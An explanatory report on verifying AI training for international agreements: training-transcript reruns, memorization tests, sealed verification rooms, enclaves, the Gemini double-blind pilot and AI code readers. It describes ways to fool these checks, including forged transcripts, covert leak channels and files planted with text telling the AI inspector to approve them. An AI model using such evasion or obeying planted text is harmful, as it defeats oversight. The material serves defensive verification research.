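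Even a record of which machines exchange data can expose some false declarations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training when the whole site is working on one large run. The pattern of connections might reveal this. The pattern would be less useful for catching a developer that declared one long run as several unrelated shorter ones, but requiring verifiably random starting weights for every run would rule out that deception.

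| Method | What it fixes | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash tree of code, settings, data and checkpoints | The developer's account of the run | None beyond ordinary computers |
| Weight snapshots | What was in a chip's memory at random moments | New chips, or existing ones with suitable security features or an attached host processor |
| Gateway at the edge of the data centre | Everything that enters or leaves | An added device; existing chips can stay |
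| Taps between servers | Samples of the data that servers exchange | Added taps; existing chips can stay |
| Taps on links between chips or to their memory | The data that individual chips exchange | Very difficult to fit |

### Rerunning part of the training

A complete rerun would be the most direct test of a transcript, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all its developers combined. In 2021, Jia and colleagues published a method called Proof-of-Learning that needs less computing power. They designed it for disputes over who owns a model, since only the party that trained the model should have the full record.

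Shavit describes the procedure. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, which gives a series W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on. The verifier confirms that W₀ looks random and picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint Wᵢ, runs the next k steps with the declared data and settings, and obtains its own version of the later checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. It accepts the pair if

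‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε

The left side is the distance between the declared and the recomputed weights. To calculate it, the verifier squares the difference for each weight, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The tolerance, ε, allows for noise from the hardware. Choi and colleagues also divide this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.2 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is 2%. The verifier would reject honest developers if the tolerance were below the normal noise, but setting it much higher could let false records pass.

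When the rule bans an architecture, the rerun checks whether the submitted code produced the model. If the developer in the invented case removed the forbidden feature from its code before submitting it, the rerun would compute something different and should end at different weights. The verifier can then compare the hash of the final checkpoint with that of the model the developer uses.

Researchers found ways to spoof the early Proof-of-Learning schemes. Newer designs add seeds derived from the data, statistical tests on every segment, and signed logs of every training step.

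Shavit's own standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, is stricter because it has to withstand a developer hiding a violation, who is better informed and better funded than a thief claiming somebody else's model. The thief does not know how the owner trained the model and gains little if the forgery costs more than training a model would, whereas the developer knows the true transcript and might willingly pay twice the original training cost for a convincing false one.

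Shavit defines such a protocol as a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure by which the developer trains and reports, and V is the verifier's check. V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. The protocol is "J-efficient" if V takes at most J computing time. It is "F-hard" if nobody can, in less than F time, turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that V accepts with more than a set probability. A transcript is substantially different if it adds or removes at least a set number of data items, or its settings differ by at least a set amount. Smaller falsehoods, such as leaving out three forbidden documents, might therefore pass.

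Shavit left it to others to find a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure. In the meantime, a verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer would have to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it would face.

### Trials on small models

Choi and colleagues tested their checks on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

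The main test uses a temporary memory effect. Shortly after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has not seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures the advantage by subtracting the model's error on the passage from its average error on text held back from training. If the record is true, the advantage should peak at the first checkpoint after the passage appeared. The test takes little compute because the verifier only runs the model on a sample of the data. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

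The experimenters then made several kinds of false record. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they invented intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the expected peaks were missing, even when they tested only 1% of the data. They also left data out of some segments while claiming to have trained on it. Testing 1% of the data again consistently distinguished these segments from honest ones, even when they had left out only 5%.

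Undeclared additions were harder to find. The experimenters secretly increased the data in one segment by 50% with more web text, or by 5% with computer code. The memory test missed these additions because the verifier cannot test for data it does not know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and a rerun confirmed that something was wrong. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so their method cannot detect small copyright violations or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

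The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the training. This excludes reruns, and rerunning one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6% of the training computation. The experiment was also tiny. Its training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, estimated at six per weight per token, which is about 15 million times fewer than the invented developer's run. The verifier also needed to see the complete transcript, because Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work.

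In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build the check into the training. Their immediate aim is to let machine learning researchers trust one another's results. Their software fingerprints the weights and the optimiser state (the running figures that the training procedure uses to calculate its next change) before and after every update. It adds these fingerprints and a hash of the data to a signed chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. A random draw determines whether the software will replay the update, but only after the entry is in the chain. The replay runs on the developer's own machines. The verifier checks the finished chain, which requires a hash of the training procedure but not the procedure itself.

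To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software combines them into a much smaller set of numbers, using fixed random mixtures, and hashes those numbers. Anyone who wanted to alter the weights without changing these numbers would have to alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch when the software compares a few weights directly.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, it almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough, according to other research, to poison a model. It also caught undeclared additions far more reliably than the memory test. For the two-billion-weight model, split between two H100 chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The same slowdown would add about 220,000 chip-days to the invented developer's run.

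A spot check can miss a few false updates. If there were ten, there would be a 90% chance that all of them escaped, even if replaying a false update always exposed it. The developer cannot keep repeating the run to get a lucky draw, because the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure.

The experiments also rest on the large assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify the small program that signs the chain from inside the software. Liu and Sharma protect this program by disguising its code. This protection may be adequate for academic rankings, and perhaps for a company that would face prosecution if caught. It is much less convincing against a state that controls the machines and can assign its intelligence agency to defeat the disguise. A treaty verifier would still want evidence from outside the developer's software, such as chip snapshots or network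 logs.

### Getting the same result twice

Reruns rarely match exactly because chips round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the sum to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A chip performing thousands of additions in parallel may not finish them in the same order each time. The differences are tiny at first but grow with each training step.

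Deterministic software fixes the order of operations, so the same chips produce the same result down to the last bit. The verifier can then set the tolerance to zero, and a cheating developer can no longer pass off a small deviation as noise. The verifier can also compare hashes of the two checkpoints without handling the weights.

This once seemed to require a lot of extra computing, but the amount has fallen. Cankaya and colleagues note that many fast systems for running finished models already give identical results, provided the hardware, the low-level code and the number of requests processed together stay the same. They also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in April 2026 described deterministic code for its V4 model with supposedly little loss of speed. The American company Thinking Machines Lab reportedly loses about 5% of its speed. At that rate, the invented developer's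 run would need an extra 58,000 chip-days. These are developers' accounts of their own systems, and others may lose more speed when they adapt theirs.

The developer must also log details such as its software versions and how it divided the work among its chips. Storage is a further expense, because each checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes. A thousand checkpoints of ten terabytes each would fill ten petabytes. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce the storage needed, but each rerun would then cover more steps and, without deterministic software, accumulate more noise.

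Choi and colleagues suggest a way around this. The verifier picks one long segment, and the developer reruns it on its own chips, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the verifier to rerun. Two rounds that each divide the segment by ten would reduce 1,000 steps to 10.

However short the final piece is, the verifier's hardware must be able to reproduce the developer's results, which may be difficult if the developer uses its own specialised chips. The developer also has to load its real code, data and weights onto that hardware, so the two sides need a machine on which neither can fake the result and the verifier cannot copy the developer's secrets.

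## Running the check inside a closed facility

Researchers have proposed three ways to rerun part of a training run confidentially and release only the result of the check. The methods differ mainly in whose hardware they use.

| Arrangement | Who supplies what | What each side must trust | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facility | Verifier: hashes and tests. Prover: the matching files | Both: the same chips. Prover: also that the site is sealed and stores nothing | "Passed" or "failed" |
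| Separate computers in one sealed room | Verifier: challenges and a computer. Prover: files and a computer | Each side: its own computer, and simple optical parts that both can inspect | An answer in an agreed format, if the computers agree |
| Enclave, a protected area of a chip | Each side: its own secret files and code, some of it hidden from the other | Both: the chipmaker and the software in the enclave | A result for one or both sides |

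### A site that both sides trust

Shavit proposes a small cluster of chips with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier hashes of its settings, of every checkpoint and of each item of training data in order. The developer may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, because the verifier can use those distances to decide which segments of the training run to test. The verifier picks its segments and a random sample of the data to check against the rule. At an agreed time, the verifier sends the hashes of these items to the facility, and the developer brings the items.

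The facility hashes the developer's files and compares the results with the verifier's list. If they match, it reruns the chosen segments and compares the relevant part of the new weights with a shard that one of the developer's chips logged. The facility reports "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation. Once a transcript has passed, the verifier can run more programs at the same site to check whether the training run obeyed the rules, for example by measuring the share of a certain kind of data or scoring the final model.

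The verifier never sees the files, so it must be sure that the facility computes correctly. The developer must be sure that the facility can't communicate with anyone and has no storage that outlasts the check. A third party could run the facility, or the two sides could oversee it jointly if they can't agree on a third party.

Shavit concludes that the developer discloses no training data, weights or settings this way. The developer still reveals a little about them, because the list of hashes shows how many data items and checkpoints there were, and the distances between checkpoints depend partly on settings such as the size of each update.

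The facility would have to be fairly large. In the invented case, repeating 0.1% of the run would take about 1,160 chip-days at the H100's full speed. If each checkpoint takes ten terabytes, the facility would need 125 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold one checkpoint. Those chips would take a little over nine days to do the rerun. Shavit suggests building a separate facility for each type of AI chip to avoid compatibility problems, but warns that maintaining them may be quite challenging.

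Harack and colleagues also include a jointly verified data centre in one of their schemes. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Rivals that trust no common chip

A company and its regulator might both accept chips from an established manufacturer, but rival states probably would not. Cankaya advises researchers to give up on building an advanced processor that rival states could both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of chemical impurities during manufacture. The sabotage added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, so it would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

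According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Simple equipment was enough for CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go", but repeating a training step requires far more complicated hardware.

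In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own computer to a sealed room inside the prover's data centre, and a third party supplies another. The three computers should come from different supply chains and run different software, so that they are unlikely to share a weakness. Both sides need to inspect only the parts that control where data can go. The most important is an optical splitter like those in the network gateway. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

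A check goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends in a random selection of hashes from the record that the prover committed to earlier. The link into the room has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The prover watches it for any light travelling the wrong way.
2. The prover supplies the matching data and the details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, repeats the computation and tests the result against the rule.
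4. The computers compare their answers. If they agree, an answer in the agreed format leaves the room, and both sides receive a copy. If all is well, it may contain only the hashes that the computers checked. If not, it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The verifier's computer handles the prover's secrets unencrypted, so the prover controls the signals that leave it. The prover's equipment converts each outgoing light signal to electricity and then back to light, which removes any pattern hidden in the original beam. It also sends the signal on at a random or fixed time, so the timing carries no message. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's computer, which can confirm that the prover has not changed the answer.

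A prover that cannot produce data matching its own hash has failed the challenge outright, but a result that differs from the one the prover recorded is more ambiguous. If the computers disagree with one another, no answer leaves the room and an investigation begins. Otherwise, the prover's computer could block every guilty verdict by disagreeing with it. Cankaya does not settle how an investigation would proceed because he considers that partly a political question.

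### Repeating the work on the verifier's machine

A verifier that uses its own machine knows which program ran. However, the machine may be too slow, because a state may be able to build a simple computer that it trusts completely, but not a cluster of trustworthy AI chips.

Cankaya suggests using a small trusted computer to send the inputs to fast chips that the verifier does not trust, while withholding the result that the prover claims. In a training check, the chips would receive the earlier checkpoint, the code and the data, but not the later checkpoint. Without it, the chips could not copy the prover's answer, even if the prover's intelligence agency had sabotaged them. The trusted computer would then compare the chips' result with the prover's.

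The verifier could also use different chips from the prover's and imitate the original arithmetic in software. It would need the same log of hardware and software details as any exact rerun. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a finished model with four billion weights, but not on a training run, and he did not optimise the software for speed. If the imitation ran ten times slower than the original chips, the nine-day rerun in the invented case would take about three months.

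Cankaya's detailed example also follows a single request to a finished model. Training spreads each step over many more chips, so the prover may have to commit to a record of everything entering and leaving an entire cluster. The sealed room would work the same way, but each challenge would bring much more data into it.

Because checking happens after recording, the verifier can recheck old records with better screening software, so a prover that wants to cheat has to anticipate tests that nobody has written yet. The prover also has to keep the records for as long as the agreement allows these later checks.

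### How much a slow leak can carry

No room is perfectly sealed, because a computer can send faint signals through radio waves, sound or its power cable. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels in a data centre below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

Limiting how fast data can leave the room protects a model's weights much better than it protects an algorithm. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 250 years to send out at one kilobit per second. A 10-kilobyte description of an algorithm, enough for about 250 short lines of code, contains only 80,000 bits and would take 80 seconds.

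| Rate of the leak | A trillion one-byte weights | A 10-kilobyte algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 80 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per minute | 15 million years | 8 weeks |
| 1 bit per hour | 900 million years | 9 years |

A limit that keeps weights safe for centuries therefore gives an algorithm no useful protection. Even the slowest rate in the table may be too fast. If a rival has narrowed a secret method down to 1,000 known possibilities, it needs only ten bits to learn which one the developer uses. So Cankaya sets a stricter standard for the sealed room than for the rest of the data centre, and warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter there. The room might need only three racks of servers, so the prover can guard it much more closely than a whole data centre.

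The two sides can also restrict the official answer to one bit, "passed" or "failed". This helps only if they also agree on the questions in advance, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish a million designs. The small trusted computers in Cankaya's design could enforce this by running only programs that both sides have signed.

Faults can also leak information. The verifier's computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer, and the verifier would notice that no result had arrived. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. A deliberate fault can leak more if the program also controls when it occurs. In a year with 10,000 checks, the choice of which check to spoil can convey about 13 bits, and the choice of which ten about 111. At ten faults a year, leaking the full 10-kilobyte description would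 take about 720 years, but 111 bits could still identify a known method or reveal several important settings.

Combining the results would close most of this channel. If the room issued one report a month covering all its checks, the twelve reports could carry at most about 19 bits a year, even if silence counted as a third possible answer besides "passed" and "failed". But the verifier would learn of a violation later, and would not know which check had failed until an investigation began.

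The prover might prefer to keep its secrets only on machines it trusts. The verifier's hardware would then have nothing to leak, but the verifier would no longer know whether the prover's machine had run the declared program. It would have to rely on a mathematical proof or on limits it could measure from outside. Cankaya's room avoids this problem by containing a computer from each side and letting the prover's equipment handle the data that leaves.

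After the check, a computer could still hold secret data in an unused part of a disk, and someone could later carry that disk out. One way to wipe a machine is to fill all its memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of that data within a time limit. The machine can return them in time only if it has overwritten whatever was there before. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

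Wiping works less well for algorithms than for weights. If it clears all but a millionth of a ten-terabyte store, the remaining ten megabytes can still hold a thousand 10-kilobyte descriptions of algorithms. Solid-state drives also contain spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach, and Cankaya lists such leftover memory as an open problem. Using computers without permanent storage, as Shavit proposes, or destroying the drives on site would be safer. The verifier may have to leave its own computer at the facility permanently.

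Cankaya has not yet worked out how to power the room safely or how to install equipment from parties that distrust one another. He also leaves open how many rooms there should be. With a room in every data centre, secrets would never have to leave the site, but each room is another place where they could leak.

### Enclaves

Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider face a milder version of this problem, because the provider could look at their data. Chipmakers sell enclaves to prevent that. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) adapts enclaves for two organisations that want to run a test without showing each other their secrets.

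An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signature. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud provider that removed the memory could not read its contents.

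The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation. Before uploading anything, each user compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. The user also sends a new random number, which must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as current.

An attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. If the software allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip had signed the list and change the program. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. Outsiders should also be able to rebuild the software from public code and get the same hash, since otherwise they know only that some fixed program is running. The chip's own lowest-level software is closed-source, so they have to trust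 the manufacturer for that part.

If all this works, the cloud provider can read or falsify the computation only by colluding with the chipmaker. Two parties that distrust each other can use the same protection. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer. They agree on a short public program, check that the enclave is running it and enter their bank balances. The program outputs the answer, deletes everything and shuts down.

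### Hiding part of the code

In the millionaires example, both parties can read the whole program, but an AI company does not want an outside evaluator to read all the code that runs its model, because some of it is secret. The evaluator worries that hidden code could copy the test questions and send them to the company.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains basic operations from open-source libraries such as PyTorch, for example adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data over a network. The company's secret is how it combines these operations, so it can disclose the list without revealing its design.

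One side rents the enclave and starts it. That side can switch it off but has no other privilege. Both sides check the attestation. If their programs must fit together closely, they can first exchange dummy versions of the model and the test. Each side then uploads its real files and its code, with the sensitive parts hidden. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the approved list, and each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved. The enclave then sends the result to one or both sides, as agreed.

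### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of this method in August 2026. The company wanted to show that outsiders could test a commercial model without the risk of their questions later entering its training data, which could inflate its scores. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software that coordinated the test took nearly a decade to develop and had more than 400 contributors.

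AVERI, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google loaded the model's weights into an enclave in its own cloud. The enclave used a single H100 chip and an Intel processor that also encrypted its memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff then judged. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

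A previous trial in 2024, with the British AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The new pilot was a considerable advance because it involved real secrets on both sides. It also showed that organisations with secrets to protect were willing to use the method.

Trask and colleagues did not report the model's scores or measure how much the enclave slowed the test. Their figure of less than 5% extra computing comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip. If the figure also held for a training check, the nine-day rerun in the invented case would take less than half a day longer. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

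The pilot did not fully test the approved list. Google's code for running the model contained proprietary functions that the engineers did not have time to replace with open-source ones, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or have all of it checked against the list, a limitation it knew about and accepted.

Google's role weakened the protection further. The case for enclaves depends on the cloud provider having too little reason to collude with the chipmaker against a user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so it was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The source code of the enclave's operating system was public, but outsiders could not rebuild the exact version in use because doing so required private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that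 relying on Google's attestation service requires more trust in Google, and they leave this problem to future work.

AVERI was therefore well protected against a careless leak of its prompts into later training data, but less so against deliberate cheating by Google. The published account also comes entirely from the participants. Half of the paper's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to the partner organisations.

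A stricter trial could use another company's cloud, an operating system that anyone can rebuild, and an attestation that the evaluator verifies itself. A larger model would also need more chips. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would fill at least thirteen H100s. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections between machines.

Those improvements might satisfy a regulator that can investigate and punish a dishonest company, but they would not satisfy a rival state. Cankaya doubts that governments would trust commercial chipmakers to resist a foreign government, let alone the chipmakers' own. For example, an American chipmaker's certificate would give China little assurance about an American developer, even if China carefully checked the signature.

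### What the approved list does not prove

In a training check, the verifier may also want to hide part of its code so that the developer cannot design a model to evade the test. The approved list can stop the hidden test program from opening a network connection, but the program's result still leaves the enclave. A ten-digit score could carry up to 33 bits of the developer's secret. The AVERI pilot released much more information, since staff read the model's written responses. This was reasonable for a test of harmful answers, but a check on a secret algorithm would need a much smaller output.

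The approved list also cannot show that the developer followed a training rule, only that hidden code cannot send data out of the enclave. Suppose the developer in the invented case blacks out the disputed lines. Hidden reasoning uses the same additions and multiplications as readable reasoning, so either version would pass the check against the list. The listed operations are too basic to reveal the developer's design, so they cannot distinguish a forbidden design from a permitted one.

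The pilot tested how a finished model behaved, not how Google had trained it. To check a training run, the enclave would also have to compare the developer's files with hashes recorded earlier and repeat a segment of the training, as in Shavit's neutral facility. Even a match would not show whether the hidden lines were lawful.

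## Judging code that the checker may not read

Rerunning the training in a sealed facility can show that the developer's code produced the model, but the code must still be checked against the rule. In the invented case, the facility holds a file that contains both the disputed lines and the secret method. A program, an AI model or a person must decide whether those lines let the model pass hidden states from one reasoning step to the next, and report the answer without describing the method.

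### Why no program can judge every program

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on the automatic checking of programs. If some programs have a certain behaviour, such as eventually stopping, and others lack it, no program can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "while", which are easy by comparison.

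No detector can always tell whether a program will use hidden reasoning. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The program would use hidden reasoning if the detector answered "lawful" and avoid it if the detector answered "forbidden", so either answer would be wrong. A detector that never answered would also have failed.

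This rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A verifier could still use one that rejects any program it cannot confirm obeys the rules, though it would also reject some programs that do obey them. An agreement could also require developers to write their code in a form simple enough to analyse.

It also helps that the run has already happened. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier checking a recorded run only has to show that hidden behaviour did not appear too often on the recorded inputs, which it can test by replaying a sample of them. They think this may be much easier than the general problem of finding backdoors, where an inspector must show that the behaviour will never appear on any input. But a replay gives no information about inputs the run never had, so a rule about what a finished model may do later still requires someone or something to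 examine the code.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost to the developer | How errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard frame for training code | The weights changed only through ordinary training steps | A second, plainer version of the code | Unusual but lawful training does not fit |
| Graph of basic operations | Which results feed into which | Plain substitutes for hand-tuned code | The checker rejects a connection that the developer can locate |
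| AI reader | Whether the code appears to match a description in words | No loss of speed, but each answer reveals a little | Answers change from one reading to the next |
| Human readers | What an unfamiliar design is for | No loss of speed, but the readers learn the secret | Readers disagree |

### A standard frame for training code

Baker and colleagues propose dividing the training code into functions with fixed jobs. One function runs the model on a batch of data and calculates its error, or loss. Another calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each weight. The third, the update rule, turns gradients into changes to the weights. In symbols:

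gᵢ = ∇_W L(f_Wᵢ(Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is a batch of data, f is the model with weights Wᵢ, L is the loss, gᵢ is the gradient and u is the update rule. The developer supplies the functions, and the verifier supplies the program that connects them. Each function runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can access only the inputs it needs.

Without such a frame, a developer could write "training" code that copies finished weights from a data file, then pass them off as learned. A rerun would reproduce these weights exactly without showing that they had been learned. Inside the frame, the update rule receives only gradients, so it cannot copy weights from the data. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the rule to fewer than 10,000 characters of Python, including calls to standard libraries, which is enough for common rules such as Adam but leaves little room for anything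 else. Reinforcement learning uses the same kinds of update rule, so the frame could cover training that Choi and colleagues' protocol does not.

The verifier can also replace the developer's gradient function with one it knows to be correct and compare the results, or change the data and see whether the weights change as expected. If the weights come out the same on different data, the program isn't learning from the data. A dishonest developer could still try to build a trick into the permitted functions, but would have much less freedom.

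In the invented case, the frame narrows the search but does not settle the dispute. The secret method and any hidden reasoning would both be in the function that runs the model, which the frame restricts least. If the training program has 100,000 lines and this function has 2,000, the verifier can focus its other checks on 2% of the code.

Fast training code often mixes these jobs together. Baker and colleagues say that developers may therefore have to submit two versions, one that fits the frame and one that runs at the original speed. The verifier would check that their results are similar enough. Training would still run at full speed, but checking it could take longer. If the version that fits the frame ran five times slower, repeating 0.1% of the invented run would take 5,800 chip-days instead of 1,160, or 46 days instead of nine on 125 chips. The two versions would also round numbers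 differently, so the verifier would have to tolerate small discrepancies. Comparing them on a sample of inputs could miss a difference that appears only on rare ones.

### Checking the data as well

The data needs its own checks because it can contain results that the developer calculated beforehand, or teach the model a backdoor. Baker and colleagues describe several such checks. A program can compare how often each token occurs with the pattern in ordinary text or code. An existing model can try to predict the data, and will usually do worse on material unlike its training data. A capable AI model can also read samples and look for signs of disguise.

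The developer can help by tracing a random sample of the training data to its source. For each item, it would give the position in a public dataset, name the supplier, or produce the program that generated it. This fails if somebody planted the material in the public dataset or the supplier was an accomplice. The verifier could insist on datasets old enough to make planting material in advance impractical, but the model would then miss newer data and might perform worse.

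All these checks can wrongly flag unfamiliar code or data as deceptive. A dataset in a less common language or a new kind of synthetic data may look odd. Baker and colleagues say that data and code validation can't establish compliance by itself but strengthens other methods, above all reruns. They still list better tests for deceptive code and data among the main research problems.

### Programs written as graphs

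A stricter agreement could require the developer to describe the model as a computation graph, which lists basic operations, such as multiplying two arrays of numbers, and records which operations use each result. Machine learning compilers already translate programs into such graphs, and StableHLO is an open format for them. If the agreed format forbids open-ended loops, every program in it must finish and a checker can follow every connection. Rice's theorem does not apply to such a restricted format because it cannot express every possible program.

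The approved list in the Gemini pilot controlled which operations hidden code could use. A graph also shows how the operations connect, which in the invented case distinguishes a lawful design from a forbidden one.

An ordinary language model passes information through a stack of layers to produce each token. Later tokens can use internal results from earlier ones, but the information moves up at least one layer each time. In a model with 100 layers, a calculation can therefore pass through at most 100 layers before the model has to write something down. If the model instead sends its top layer's output back to the bottom layer for the next token, the calculation can continue unseen, and after 1,000 tokens it may have passed through 100,000 layers.

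A checker could join the graphs for successive tokens, measure the longest path that does not pass through a written token, and report only whether that path exceeds an agreed limit. This would test the architecture rule directly and could reveal as little as one bit, but it could not show that the written reasoning was faithful.

The checker could also reject a lawful model. If the secret method added a long connection during training that carried no information in the finished model, the graph might still exceed the limit. The developer could find this out before training by running the same checker on its own machines. It could then change the method or ask for an exception, although the request would reveal something about the method.

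Hand-tuned code is the main burden. Developers write low-level routines to use their chips efficiently, and they would have to supply a plain graph that does the same thing as each routine. Some models also use different paths for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. A graph that includes every possible path may make such a model look more suspicious than it is.

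Formal verification would go further by proving mathematically that code behaves in a certain way. Baker and colleagues warn that it could severely restrict how engineers write code and slow their work.

### An AI model as the reader

Some rules are easier to express in words than as limits on a graph. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI model reads private code and answers questions about it.

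The developer first gives the reader a hash of every file. The verifier uses its own AI agent to break a broad question into narrower ones. To answer them, the reader can list, search and open the files, within a limit such as 50 requests per question. A filter then restricts each answer that leaves to true, false, unsure or error. The reader's explanation goes into a log that only the developer can decrypt. The developer and the reader sign a chain of hashes that covers everything the reader saw.

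Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits, which means a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron notes that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit cryptographic key. An algorithm needs stricter protection, because 80 bits are enough to pick out one design from a trillion trillion. The verifier's agent also chooses each question based on earlier answers, so the prototype lacks the sealed room's safeguard of questions agreed in advance.

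Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview read the code. For each paper, two of the questions asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. The system gave the expected "yes" to 37 of these 42 questions, and the other five answers seemed correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron gave the verifier's agent the wrong papers, all 42 answers were "no". Each inspection with the right paper took about 20 to 85 minutes.

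The prototype also checked its own code against a draft of Rowstron's paper. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but the code didn't have them yet. The prototype reported that the code only partly matched the paper and identified the missing limits. A treaty check would similarly compare a developer's declaration with the developer's code.

Vaguer questions gave much less stable results. Three of them asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The choice of paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed when the paper did. Rowstron thinks most of these were borderline cases and suggests asking for probabilities. A precise question about hidden states might get steadier answers, but the experiment did not include one. An inspector's verdict alone is poor grounds for accusing a state if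 its answers about identical code change this often.

The trial also did little to test secrecy, because it used an emulated enclave and sent the code to an outside AI service. Rowstron describes a more private version in which a smaller model runs entirely inside the enclave, but expects that model to reason less well.

The developers of the 21 programs also had no reason to deceive the AI reader. A dishonest developer could put text in its files that tells the AI to approve them. Rowstron concedes that the reader can't avoid processing such text, because it has to read the files. But the developer would have to plant the text before the inspection starts, and the signed record would preserve evidence of it. This might deter a company that could later face a court, but a state could refuse to open the record, so the verifier might never see the evidence.

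### Who chooses the reader

In the prototype, the developer provides the account with the outside AI service, so that the developer's own confidentiality contract covers the code. This also lets the developer choose the AI that inspects its code. A rival state would worry that the developer had trained the AI to overlook certain code. If the verifier supplied the AI instead, the developer would worry that the verifier had trained it to raise alarms too often, since frequent alarms could become an excuse for deeper inspection. Examining the AI's weights would not resolve either worry, because there is no reliable way to find such a tendency in them.

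The verifier will want to keep the model that inspects the code secret from the developer, like its other tests. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting it in the same confidential hardware that protects the developer's files. But the developer would then have to accept verdicts from a model it could not examine.

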